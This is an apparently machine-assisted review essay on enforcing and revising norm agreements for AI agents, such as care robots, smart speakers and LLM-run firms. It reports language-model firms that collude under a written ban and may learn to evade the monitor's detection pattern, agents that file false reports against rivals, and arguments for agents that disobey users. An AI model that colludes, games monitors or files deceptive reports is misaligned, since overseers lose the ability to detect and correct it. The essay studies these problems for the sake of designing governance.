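The last row reintroduces the fault that the new measure was meant to remove. The one-minute limit is also missing, so the robot would have to obey a refusal indefinitely unless a smoke alarm sounded.

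The description is probably a loose summary, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to run a robot. But programmers often work from summaries, and this one is easy to believe because it matches the rule's original purpose of respecting a refusal. The account of the robot's training has the same gap. It mentions examples of falls with and without the user's assent, but none that distinguish a refusal from silence.

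A rule and its implementation come to differ in this way because the same norm exists in several copies: the SLEEC text, the guardrail, the training examples and the design. Whoever revises one copy has to find and revise the others. Different people may have written the copies, and the stakeholders probably read only the SLEEC text.

Engineers can keep fewer copies by having the guardrail read the SLEEC text directly, as CO-SLEEC does. They can also repeat the formal check whenever a rule or an implementation changes. If they modelled the guardrail as described and checked it against R3', the tool should report a short sequence in which the robot finds a person on the floor, the person does not respond, and four minutes pass without a call.

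## What happens when the agreement is broken?

A system can enforce an agreement by making forbidden actions impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or by leaving them possible, monitoring for them and imposing sanctions. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) compares the two methods by the courses that events in a system can take. Regimentation removes the courses that break a norm, which prevents breaches but gives agents less autonomy. Sanctions leave those courses open and work much like fines.

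### When blocking does more harm than a breach

Some researchers think that a rule nobody can break is not a norm. Singh (2024), in *Norms and Organizations*, writes that a norm "must be violable". His example is an insurer that wants to approve any car part costing more than $500 before a mechanic orders it. An ordering system could block such orders until the insurer approves them, but a mechanic who needs a part urgently would have to wait. If the parties state the requirement as a norm, the mechanic can order the part and answer for it afterwards. The insurer can still see that the order came before the approval.

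The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) names two drawbacks of regimentation. Regimentation fails in emergencies, when a driver may have good reason to exceed the speed limit. It also assumes that engineers can build the constraint, which they can't do for many obligations. For example, a smart speaker's software can block a recording from being sent, but it can't guarantee that a warning gets through when the network is down.

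Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot guide dog to cross because the light is green, but the dog refuses because it has detected a car running the red light. They also worry that, because people are much easier to constrain online than on a street, operators of digital services may be tempted to block disobedience instead of relying on norms. People could then lose basic rights, and operators would no longer learn from disobedience that a norm works badly.

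The argument is stronger for the mechanic than for a machine. An agent that can break a norm for a good reason can also break it for a bad one, and the parties may have written the norm because they distrust the agent's judgement. The choice between blocking a breach and penalising it afterwards probably depends on whether anyone can undo the breach and how well a program can recognise the exceptions. A fine cannot retrieve a private recording that a speaker has published, so blocking makes sense there. A care robot that calls an ambulance against the user's wishes annoys the user and perhaps leaves them with a bill, but the user could die if a guardrail wrongly stopped the call.

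### Five steps from an event to a response

If a breach is possible, someone has to deal with it. For example, a visitor might complain that the device never told them it was recording, which it must do within one minute unless it is answering an alarm.

| Step | What the enforcer must establish | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | whether the device told the visitor | the log shows that it played a message, not that anyone heard it |
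| Classify | whether an alarm excused the silence | the alarm and the device have clocks that disagree |
| Attribute | who caused the silence | a guest had muted the device |
| Decide | whether to warn, fine, suspend or forgive | an honest fault gets the same penalty as a deliberate one |
| Record | what happened and why the enforcer responded as it did | the party at fault keeps the file |

Theoretical work often simplifies the first step, which is detecting the breach. *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, for instance, assumes a perfect monitor for each norm. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) drops that assumption. Its experiments vary the chance that a monitor sees an action and measure the share of breaches it detects. A monitor can infer some actions it did not see. For example, a missing recording means that somebody deleted it. The monitor can't infer spoken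 notice this way, because speech leaves no such trace.

Monitors can also mistake compliance for a breach. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates a pandemic in which a norm bars visibly ill agents from public places. The agents mistake a healthy agent for an ill one 20% of the time and a critically ill agent for a healthy one 10% of the time. They judge breaches by what they perceive, so a healthy agent can end up in quarantine.

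Even in a small factory, it can be hard to tell what caused a violation. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and milk. If a bottle holds too little, the program that controls the valve may have estimated the flow incorrectly, or residue may have clogged the valve. The filling station starts by correcting the program's estimate. After three consecutive failures it has the valve clean itself, and after five the plant stops sending the station orders or calls a person to repair it. The plant can respond without first identifying the cause, which is sensible here because a wrong guess wastes only a few bottles.

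Yan and colleagues want agents to supervise one another, because a central authority becomes impractical in large, scattered systems. In their model, a detector notices conduct that a norm covers, an evaluator judges it and picks a sanction, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator updates the rules. The paper's bottling example shows how to program the first three roles but leaves out the controller and the legislator. It also reports no measurements, so it doesn't show whether sanctions lead to better-filled bottles.

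Yan and colleagues also deal with enforcers who do nothing. In a sample program, Alice incurs a fine if she misses a deadline, unless she is in an emergency. Bob then has two seconds to collect the fine, and if he fails, the program requires his removal from the system. They assume that the environment carries out the removal automatically, so the final sanction does not depend on another agent's compliance.

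### Breaches with a reason

Slavkovik and colleagues think that detecting a breach is not enough, because agents break norms for different reasons. They distinguish four types of disobedience:

| Type | Example | Does the agent want others to know? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | no | sanction it and review the monitoring |
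| Justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | it doesn't matter | record the breach and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | activists post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | yes | sanction it and record the protest |
| Trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines don't matter | yes | sanction it and ignore it as a call for reform |

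The enforcer first works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke them. It then asks the agent for a reason and checks it against the evidence. Unintentional breaches form a separate class and usually get a milder response. If the agent publicises the breach, gives no reason and seems to be provoking a sanction, the enforcer treats the breach as trolling. A breach that fits no other class counts as a direct violation. A waiver cancels the sanction but doesn't change the norm. The breach stays on record, so an auditor can later count how often the enforcer made exceptions.

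The scheme depends on reasons the agent supplies, and a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. Hospital records can confirm a medical emergency, but a claim that the road looked safe is much harder to check. Slavkovik and colleagues offer a conceptual design without a simulation. They assume the enforcer makes no mistakes and leave appeals to future work. They also leave out whistleblowing, so the scheme has no class for a smart speaker that reports its household to the police.

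### How large a sanction must be

An agent that weighs gains against losses will keep a norm only if breaking it does not pay. Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *p* the probability that the enforcer detects it and *S* the sanction. The expected loss is *p* times *S*, so deterrence requires

*pS* > *g*

If an offender gains 10 by breaking the agreement and the enforcer detects breaches at a rate of 0.2, the sanction must exceed 50 to deter the breach. Doubling the detection rate lowers that threshold to 25. An enforcer that detects few breaches therefore needs harsh sanctions, but a sanction can't take more than the offender has to lose. If the offender has only 40 to lose, the enforcer must detect more than a quarter of breaches to deter them.

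False alarms weaken deterrence, because an agent that keeps the norm may suffer the sanction too. If the enforcer wrongly sanctions a compliant agent with probability *q*, compliance itself has an expected cost of *qS*, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)*S* > *g*

For the same gain and detection rate, this gives:

| False-alarm rate | Sanction must exceed | Expected loss of a compliant agent at that sanction |
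|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 30 |
| 0.20 | no sanction is enough | – |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, a compliant agent can expect to lose as much on each occasion as a breach would earn, so it may prefer to leave the system. Even a rate of 0.05 leads to many unjust sanctions when breaches are rare. If agents break the norm on 100 of 1,000 occasions, the enforcer sanctions 20 of the breaches and 45 of the 900 occasions when agents complied.

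*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition without false alarms to design sanctions for firms run by language models. It compares the gain from one round of trading with the probability of detection over a longer monitoring period. This understates the sanction needed, because a firm keeps its gains from every round. If the period lasts five rounds, the firm gains 10 in each, and the probability of detection over the period is 0.2, the sanction must exceed 250.

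The calculation also assumes that offenders dislike sanctions. The activists in Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme accept theirs, and the owner of the speeding car enjoys his fines and boasts about them, so a larger fine may not deter him.

### What a sanction does to software

A fine can directly change a program's behaviour only if the program is designed or instructed to avoid losing money, as the firms' language models are when they are told to maximise profit. A sanction can also take away something the program needs, or penalise a person who can change the program.

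Loss of reputation works when other agents use reputation to decide whom to deal with. In the bottling plant, one agent keeps a score of another's performance, and a low score triggers corrections. Loss of access is more direct. Singh calls expulsion an organisation's main hold over its members, but an expelled program can return under a new name unless the organisation can recognise it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a proposal to give every agent an identity that nobody can forge.

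If breaking the agreement leads to a payment, a person or a firm has to make it. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose owner has had two beers and asks for a third. The robot's battery is low, so it goes to its charging station instead. The sanction is a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement.

The party that owes a duty may not be the one that can fulfil it. In the directed version of the recording norm, the household owes the visitor the notice. If a software fault stops the device from giving that notice, the household is answerable to the visitor but cannot repair the fault, so it needs a separate commitment from the manufacturer to fix the device and cover the loss. Without one, a fine on the household does little to deter a manufacturer that gains when the notice isn't given. If 100,000 devices run the same software and the manufacturer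 gains 10 from each, a fine calculated for one device is far too small.

Some breaches are the fault of neither the user nor the maker. When the care robot's rule about smoke conflicts with its rule about refusals, it must break one of them. The parties who approved both rules share the blame, and a fine would not make the robot safer.

### A written ban with and without fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions add anything to a written norm. Language models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products over many rounds. Each firm chose how much of each product to make and could collude by leaving one product to its rival. Some pairs had no rule against this, and some had a written ban in their instructions. A third group faced a monitor that could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, then a suspension. A firm that returned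 to competing could earn credits against its fines.

| | No rule | Written ban only | Monitor and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Each column covers 90 runs with six combinations of small models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The ban alone made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without. Sanctions reduced collusion in every combination. The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself, since the monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times.

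The effect is impressively large, but the researchers measured collusion in much the same way as the monitor detected it, by looking for concentrated markets and specialised firms. The firms clearly learned to avoid the pattern that led to fines, but they might have found another way to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage gaming. The monitored firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on recovery, so the advice may explain some of the improvement.

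The pandemic simulation suggests that advice can matter a great deal. Tzeng and colleagues compared a society that used only forced quarantine with one that replaced about half of the quarantines with hints, such as coldness towards a sick agent. The agents took a hint as a sign that a penalty might follow. At the end, 77.6% of agents were healthy with penalties alone, against 97.5% with penalties and hints. Compliance with the norm hardly differed, with 96% and 99% of infected agents staying at home. Vaccination, which no norm required, differed more, rising from 37% to 94%. All hints in the simulation were honest, which is an optimistic assumption about agents that may compete.

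Sanctions can also lead agents to obey a norm even when obeying harms them. In *Noe* (2021), a simulated society learned through sanctions to wait in a queue, but its agents did not consider the harm waiting could cause, and some died in the queue. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with sanctions that become harsher in steps. No agent in the simulations triggered the sanctions, so it is unknown whether they deter violations.

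### Reports from rivals

The parties can also report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in simulations where language models marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were built to comply with the norms. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent and ended its earnings.

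Some of the bad agents were trained on examples of harmful advice and insecure code, but not on reporting. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they still filed many false reports against their rivals, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the lake simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offences, because overfishing by others reduced its own catch.

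Ye and Steinhardt then tried four remedies:

| Remedy | What it changes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check | a small language model checks each report first | a liar loses nothing and can try again |
| Backfire | a rejected report removes the reporter | an honest mistake costs as much as a lie |
| Reputation | reports from unreliable agents count for less | an agent can mix true and false reports |
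| Escalating reputation | each further false report costs more reputation | it removes some offenders more slowly |

Under the plain reputation rule, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). The reputation starts at 0.67 and is still 0.54 after five reports of each kind. The escalating rule can count the first false report three times, the second six times, the third nine times and so on. The same agent then has a reputation of 7/53, or 0.13, and the system largely ignores that agent.

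Escalating reputation ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Backfire did better when agents lied constantly, but in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random. A designer who doesn't know what kind of offender to expect should probably prefer escalating reputation. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the checking model, as a capable offender surely would.

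### The maker as its own monitor

A manufacturer often runs the online service where its devices are registered. In that case, a visitor who complains about a silent device complains to the company that may have caused the silence. A manufacturer that monitors itself also decides what to look for and whom to tell.

The deterrence condition also applies to concealment. Suppose a maker would pay 60 for a breach that it records, and an outsider would have a 0.1 probability of discovering an omission. The maker does better by recording the breach only if the penalty for concealment exceeds 600. If the parties halved the sanction for breaches that the maker reports itself, the penalty would only need to exceed 300. But at a detection rate of 0.2, a sanction of 30 has an expected value of only 6, so a breach that gains the maker 10 becomes profitable again.

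Logs make concealment harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules of enforcement before each run, with a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. Their system records every case, its evidence and the sanction in a log that nobody can edit. An outsider can replay the log and check whether each sanction followed the published rules. Slavkovik and colleagues would also have the enforcer record every later change in how it classifies a breach, so that it cannot quietly turn a violation into an exception.

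A log contains only what the monitor detects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms and accept that it misses some early collusion. Researchers can defend that setting, but a maker could choose it to keep its own record clean. The log would then accurately record every breach the monitor detected but omit most of those that occurred.

An outside auditor can test the monitor by staging events. For the recording device, the auditor might stage 200 visits in which the device stays silent and 200 in which it gives proper notice. If the monitor flags 40 of the silent visits and 10 of the proper ones, its detection rate is about 0.2 and its false-alarm rate about 0.05. To deter a violation that gains 10, the sanction must then exceed 67. The auditor must stage the visits without warning, because a maker that knew the dates could run a better monitor on those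 days.

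## How can the agreement be changed?

When a care robot has two rules that it cannot obey together, the parties have to change the rules, because a fine does not resolve the conflict. They may also need to change them when a law changes, a new party joins, or a norm fails to serve its purpose. A change can be more complicated than deleting a line, because the effect of a norm often depends on norms that other parties wrote.

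### An unwanted duty that nobody wrote

Suppose the smart speaker's agreement contains two norms, constructed for this example:

- The police supply "a detected threat counts as an emergency".
- The household supplies "in an emergency, report to the authorities".

Two norms in the agreement together require the smart speaker to report detected threats. After it has reported several television crime dramas, all the parties want to remove this duty. The duty follows from the two norms and is not itself written in the agreement, so the parties have to remove or limit one of those norms. Logic does not determine which party's norm they should change.

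The choice has side effects. Suppose the agreement also treats a smoke alarm as an emergency and has the speaker unlock the front door in any emergency so rescuers can get in.

| Change | After a detected threat | After a smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|
| none | report and unlock | report and unlock |
| remove the police's norm | do nothing | report and unlock |
| remove the household's norm | unlock only | unlock only |
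| remove both | do nothing | unlock only |
| add an exception to reporting for threats | unlock only | report and unlock |

Adding an exception changes the least, which may be why lawyers and engineers use exceptions so often, but each one makes the agreement longer and harder to read. If an engineer has already copied the combined duty into a guardrail, the speaker will keep reporting threats no matter which line the parties delete.

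### Contraction and revision

The standard theory of such changes is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on how a legislator can remove a norm that the rest of the code implies. Most later work in the field concerned beliefs, and *Logics for Legal Dynamics* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2015) observes that researchers mostly neglected the formal study of legal change.

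AGM represents a body of beliefs or norms as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from it. Expansion adds a sentence. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough of the others that it no longer follows from what remains. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the result consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes how the Levi identity builds revision from the other two operations, by first removing whatever conflicts with the new sentence and then adding it. With ÷ for contraction and + for expansion, revising K by p gives (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

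The theory does not prescribe one way of contracting a set. It sets out postulates that any rational way should satisfy:

- **Closure.** The result includes everything that follows from it.
- **Success.** The removed sentence no longer follows, unless it is a truth of logic.
- **Inclusion.** Contraction adds nothing.
- **Vacuity.** If the sentence did not follow in the first place, nothing changes.
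- **Extensionality.** Removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same effect.
- **Recovery.** If someone removes a sentence and then puts it back, everything lost with it returns.

One method that satisfies them lists the largest parts of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of these, and keeps what the selected parts have in common. When the method is applied directly to the two written norms, the list has two entries, one containing only the police's norm and the other only the household's. If the parties treat the entries as equally good, they lose both norms, because the entries have nothing in common. To keep one, they must rank the norms, and AGM takes that ranking as given, just as the Jiminy advisor took its priority norms as given.

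### Where the postulates fit norms badly

Recovery is the least plausible postulate for norms. Suppose the parties remove the household's general norm, so the speaker no longer reports emergencies. Later they agree to restore only the duty to report detected threats. Recovery requires the general norm to return too, so the speaker would again report smoke alarms. For that to happen, the shortened agreement would have to keep an odd remnant that no one would sign: "if there is an emergency and the speaker does not report it, there is a detected threat".

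Inclusion fails once norms have exceptions. Under the norm about recording visitors, a device that is answering an alarm need not tell the visitor. Removing that permission restores the duty to tell, so the removal adds an obligation, which inclusion forbids. *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part 2008 study by Governatori and Rotolo, shows that this can happen in any cautious logic in which exceptions can override conclusions.

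They also show that an operation can satisfy every postulate and still produce absurd law. In their example, a tax rule applies the top rate to anyone with a high income. Nino has a high income, so he pays the top rate. If an official then withdraws the finding about his income, a contraction that works only on conclusions removes "high income" but keeps "top rate". It then rebuilds a code from what is left, and the new code makes everyone pay the top rate. Correcting one person's file changes the law because the operation treats facts and norms alike and ignores which rule produced which conclusion.

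In 2009, Guido Boella, Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre replaced AGM's sentences with pairs of a condition and a conclusion, as in input/output logic. Some of the AGM postulates could then no longer be expressed, and others were consistent only in some versions of the logic. The Levi identity illustrates why, since it begins by removing the negation of the new sentence, and "In an emergency, report" has no obvious negation. The negation might be a duty not to report, a permission not to report, or the absence of the norm.

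### Repeal and annulment

A norm has usually had effects by the time the parties remove it, so they must also decide whether those effects stand. Repeal, which Governatori and Rotolo call abrogation, removes a norm from that point on and normally leaves its past effects in place. Annulment treats the norm as if it had never been valid, so it cancels the past effects too.

Governatori and Rotolo give an example in which a norm of 2006 counts anyone with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislature removes the income norm, lowers the limit to €3,000 and grants needy people medical aid. Someone with an income of €4,000 would then fare as follows:

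| Treatment of the old norm | Free house | Medical aid |
|---|---|---|
| annulment | lost | no |
| repeal, keeping the house but not the status of "needy" | kept | no |
| repeal, keeping all past effects | kept | yes |

Jurists may well prefer the middle row. It shows that "keep the past effects" is too imprecise for a machine, because the right to the house and the status of being needy are both effects of the old norm, but only one should survive.

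The recording device raises the same issue. Suppose the household fails to tell a visitor on Monday that the device is recording, and the parties remove the norm on Wednesday:

| | Repeal | Annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's silence | still a breach | not a breach |
| a fine already paid | stands | the household can claim it back |
| a recording deleted because of the norm | stays deleted | stays deleted |
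| a recording that began 30 seconds before the change | the parties must decide whether the duty survives | no duty to tell |

Annulment can change what people owe one another, but it cannot restore a deleted recording. It also makes sanctions less of a deterrent, since a party that expects an annulment has less reason to obey in the meantime.

In a program, deleting a rule works reasonably well as annulment, because every conclusion that depended on it disappears too. Repeal is harder because some conclusions must remain after the rule that produced them is gone. Governatori and Rotolo tried adding a rule that blocks the old one, but this leaves the old norm in the system. Their version also blocked the old norm's direct effect, which a repeal may need to keep.

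They conclude that the system needs two timelines, one for the successive versions of the agreement and another for the dates to which each version applies. Suppose the speaker reports a threat on 10 March, and on 1 April the parties annul the reporting norm with effect from 1 March. The speaker had a duty to report the threat under the March version but not under the April version. An auditor checking whether the speaker worked properly needs the March version, while someone deciding whether the household deserves compensation needs the April one. If the manufacturer overwrites the old file, nobody can fairly check the speaker's conduct.

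Governatori and Rotolo left a complete logic of this kind to future work. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, Rotolo (2010) softened their negative conclusion, finding that revising the written rules directly can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of repeal and annulment.

### Adjusting the fine on a ring road

The parties may also learn from monitoring that a norm does not achieve its purpose, and can then change the norm or its sanction. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) automates changes to the sanction. It simulates a two-lane ring road where a city council wants short trips and few halted cars. Drivers differ in how much they will pay to exceed the speed limit. One type will pay up to 2 units, another up to 1, and a third nothing. The fourth type prefers to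 drive slowly.

The program learns how often the council's goals are met when drivers obey the limit and when they break it. The overall rate is

P(met) = P(met | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(met | broken) × P(broken)

Suppose the sanction is 1 and half the drivers speed. If the goals are met 80% of the time when drivers obey the limit and 40% of the time when they speed, the overall rate is 60%. To reach a target of 70%, the program has to cut the share of drivers who speed from 50% to 25%. Two of the four types of driver will speed if the sanction is 1, but only one will if it is 2. If the four types are equally common, the program therefore raises the sanction to 2.

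This strategy is called sensitivity. A simpler one, synergy, learns only whether obedience helps or hurts, then tries the nearest sanction that should push behaviour in the right direction. Dell'Anna and colleagues compared both with three search methods that ignore the monitoring data. Traffic could be light or heavy, with or without an obstacle, and each of these four contexts had four possible sanctions, giving 4⁴ = 256 combinations. They ran the comparison with two speed limits and three mixes of drivers.

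| Strategy | Average steps to a combination that meets the target |
|---|---|
| sensitivity | 4.98 |
| synergy | 14.73 |
| best search without data | 31.48 |
| worst search without data | 209.44 |

Dell'Anna and colleagues report averages of 9.85 steps with data and 92.39 without. One very slow method inflates the second average, so it is fairer to compare the best strategies, which differ by roughly a factor of six. That is still a large reduction, and it matters because on a real road each step would mean charging people a new fine and watching what they do.

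In one scenario, most drivers were cautious and the limit was 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h. Only 10 of the 256 combinations met the target, and they required some drivers to speed in at least three of the four contexts. This suggests that the limit was too low, but the program could change only the fine. It would have kept a bad norm and relied on drivers who were willing to pay for breaking it. Synergy also did poorly, needing 50 steps compared with about 29 for the best search without data.

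The program has information about what each type of driver will pay, detects every breach, and handles only one norm. It serves only one stakeholder, the council.

### Rewriting a norm from recorded journeys

A program can revise the norm itself by comparing it with recorded behaviour. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022), a norm is a prohibition with a condition and a deadline. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. An evaluator labels each recorded journey good or bad. Ideally, the norm would forbid all the bad journeys and none of the good ones.

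The program can weaken, strengthen or alter the norm. A weakened norm forbids fewer journeys, as when the program moves the deadline to the fifth kilometre, and a strengthened norm forbids more. An altered norm can forbid some journeys that were allowed and allow some that were forbidden, as when the program lowers the speed limit but applies it to a shorter stretch of road. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* had already defined relaxation and strengthening by whether the new norms allow more or less behaviour, but it did not tie its definitions to AGM.

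The program may be unable to find a perfect norm. Deciding whether one exists for a given set of journeys is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the smallest adequate revision is just as hard. The program therefore generates candidate norms and keeps the most accurate one, meaning the one that classifies the largest share of journeys the same way the evaluator does.

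In the extended abstract of the 2022 work, Dell'Anna and colleagues describe 100 traffic simulations, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. A 10 km journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle emitted less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per second.

| Revision | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
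|---|---|---|
| weakening | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| strengthening | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| alteration | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The original norms were random and left plenty of room for improvement, so a norm that people had negotiated might gain less. In the full set of experiments, accuracy improved by about 30% on the journeys used for the revision but only about 13% on new ones, so some of the improvement came from fitting the norm to those journeys. The recordings also show how people drove under the old norm, and people may drive differently under the new one.

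The method treats the labels as correct regardless of who assigned them. That is reasonable for a simulation, but real stakeholders would disagree about the labels. Residents beside the highway might care only about emissions, and drivers only about travel time. With the smart speaker, the police could label a report good and the household could label the same report bad. A party that controls the labels can change the norm without proposing an amendment, so the parties need to agree on the labels as carefully as on the norms.

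### Changing an agent while it runs

Some of the things an agent should respect, such as one user's habits or a home's customs, become known only after deployment. Calinescu and colleagues cite work by Partis and others (2025) on norm-aware workflow adaptation, which explores how agents can change their behaviour in response to signals about norms that they receive while running. The agent must first notice these signals. For instance, a care robot might learn that a user who refuses help after a fall becomes distressed if it calls anyone soon afterwards.

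A proof made before deployment covers only the rules as they were then. Calinescu and colleagues list adaptation that preserves such guarantees as an open challenge. Their guardrails are separate from the agent's core, so engineers can update them without fully retraining the agent, but a quick update may still be unsafe.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by proving that a range of settings is safe, not just one. For example, after a single fall, the care robot's ban on calling against the user's wishes is safe as long as it is shorter than the two-minute deadline for reporting smoke. Once an engineer has proved this, the robot can extend one user's ban from 60 to 100 seconds on its own.

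Two changes can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Suppose the fire service shortens the deadline for the call to 90 seconds. The new deadline is compatible with the original 60-second ban, and the 100-second ban is compatible with the original two-minute deadline. Together, the two changes leave no time for the call if the alarm sounds within ten seconds of the fall. A robot that adapts therefore has to check its new setting against the current rules, not those that applied when it left the factory.

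Any other change should wait until the rules have been rechecked for faults and the design has been rechecked against the rules. But when engineers discovered that R3 could leave an unconscious user on the floor, it would have been wrong to keep a deployed robot on that rule for months while they completed a proof. The agreement could let engineers suspend a dangerous norm at once and use a cautious default instead, such as calling for help. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless the parties confirmed it.

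### Who may propose and who must consent

In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo note that the law typically regulates its own changes. An agreement for a machine should do this too, with norms that define a valid amendment. The experiments on revision are little help here, because their programs choose the new norms or sanctions without anyone's consent.

There is little reason to restrict who may propose a change, because the household, a visitor who has complained, an auditor and a program that analyses monitoring data may each find a fault that the others missed. But letting the program enact its own proposals would give it more authority than any of the parties.

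Consent is harder to arrange. It would be better to require it from everyone whose duties or protections change than only from the party that supplied the norm. The stakeholder marks in Liao and colleagues' notation identify the supplier, but a change can affect others too. If the police withdraw their norm about threats, for example, the household's door no longer unlocks after a threat, even though the household's own norm is unchanged. A checker could search for cases in which the old and new versions produce different verdicts, so that the parties could see whom each difference affects.

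If all those parties have a veto, any party that profits from a fault can block its repair. A manufacturer that gains when visitors are not told about recordings has no reason to approve a change. The parties could instead let norms expire unless they renew them, but then a manufacturer could remove a norm it dislikes by refusing to renew it. Majority voting prevents a single party from blocking a repair or a renewal, but it lets the manufacturer and the regulator outvote the household. The methods for negotiating and voting on the original agreement have the same weaknesses when used to change it, but the parties now also know who benefits from the existing terms.

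### How a new version reaches 100,000 devices

Devices do not all update at once, because some are offline and some owners postpone the installation. If a new version of the agreement took effect on each device when it was downloaded, two neighbours' speakers could follow different norms on the same evening.

Governatori and Rotolo label each rule with the time at which it enters the system and the time at which it takes effect, and an engineer can use these dates to coordinate an update. The parties might adopt version 4 on 1 April and have it take effect on 15 April, so that most devices can install it beforehand and switch together. The version also has to settle some practical details:

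- A device that is in the middle of a recording finishes it under version 3 or switches at once.
- A device that has missed the update continues under version 3 or stops the functions that the new norms govern.
- Every log entry names the version that the device was using, so that an auditor can apply the right norms.
- A device refuses to go back to an earlier version unless the parties approve this as a new amendment.

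The right choice may depend on the reason for the change. An old rule about reminders can stay in force for another week without much harm, but one that leaves unconscious people on the floor should not stay that long.

### Preventing one party from changing the terms

Singh distinguishes power from authorisation. The manufacturer may have no authorisation to amend the agreement alone, but it has the power to do so, because it can send new software to every device. Monitoring can reveal such a change afterwards, but it could be prevented if devices installed a set of norms only when all the parties whose consent is required had signed it with cryptographic keys. A household that loses its key would then need a way to replace it, and whoever issues the replacement could sign in the household's name.

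Signatures protect only the text of the norms. The manufacturer usually writes the software that checks the signatures, so an outsider has to inspect that software too. The manufacturer can also leave the norms untouched and alter the program that detects threats. The speaker would then report different conversations even though the agreement was still correctly signed. An auditor could catch this by playing the same test recordings to the speaker after every software update and asking the manufacturer to explain each changed decision.

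## Does the written agreement say what its parties meant, and whom does it bind?

Signatures can show that every party accepted the same text, but not that they all understood it the same way. Under the norm about recording visitors, a device that is not responding to an alarm must tell a visitor within a minute that it is recording them, or else delete the recording. A burglar might climb in through a window without setting off an alarm, and the device would start recording him. If he counts as a visitor, the device must either tell him about the recording or destroy the evidence. The household never meant to agree to that, but the text makes no exception for intruders.

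### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this problem in 1961. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is a vehicle, but fluent speakers can disagree about a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. A general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Better drafting can't remove the fringe, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. When a child brings a toy car to the park, the town must make a choice it didn't make when it passed the rule, between a quiet park and the children's fun.

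Hart's second reason is harder to deal with in an agreement among stakeholders. An engineer could correct the text if the parties had a view about burglars and expressed it badly, but if they never thought about burglars, they had no shared intention for the engineer to recover.

The parties could add a constitutive norm that a person who enters without permission does not count as a visitor. Someone must then decide who has permission, because the man at the window might be the daughter's boyfriend or a landlord who has lost his key.

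### Why contracts work although they are incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that instructions to machines have the same gaps as contracts between people. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what happens for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall far short of that. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

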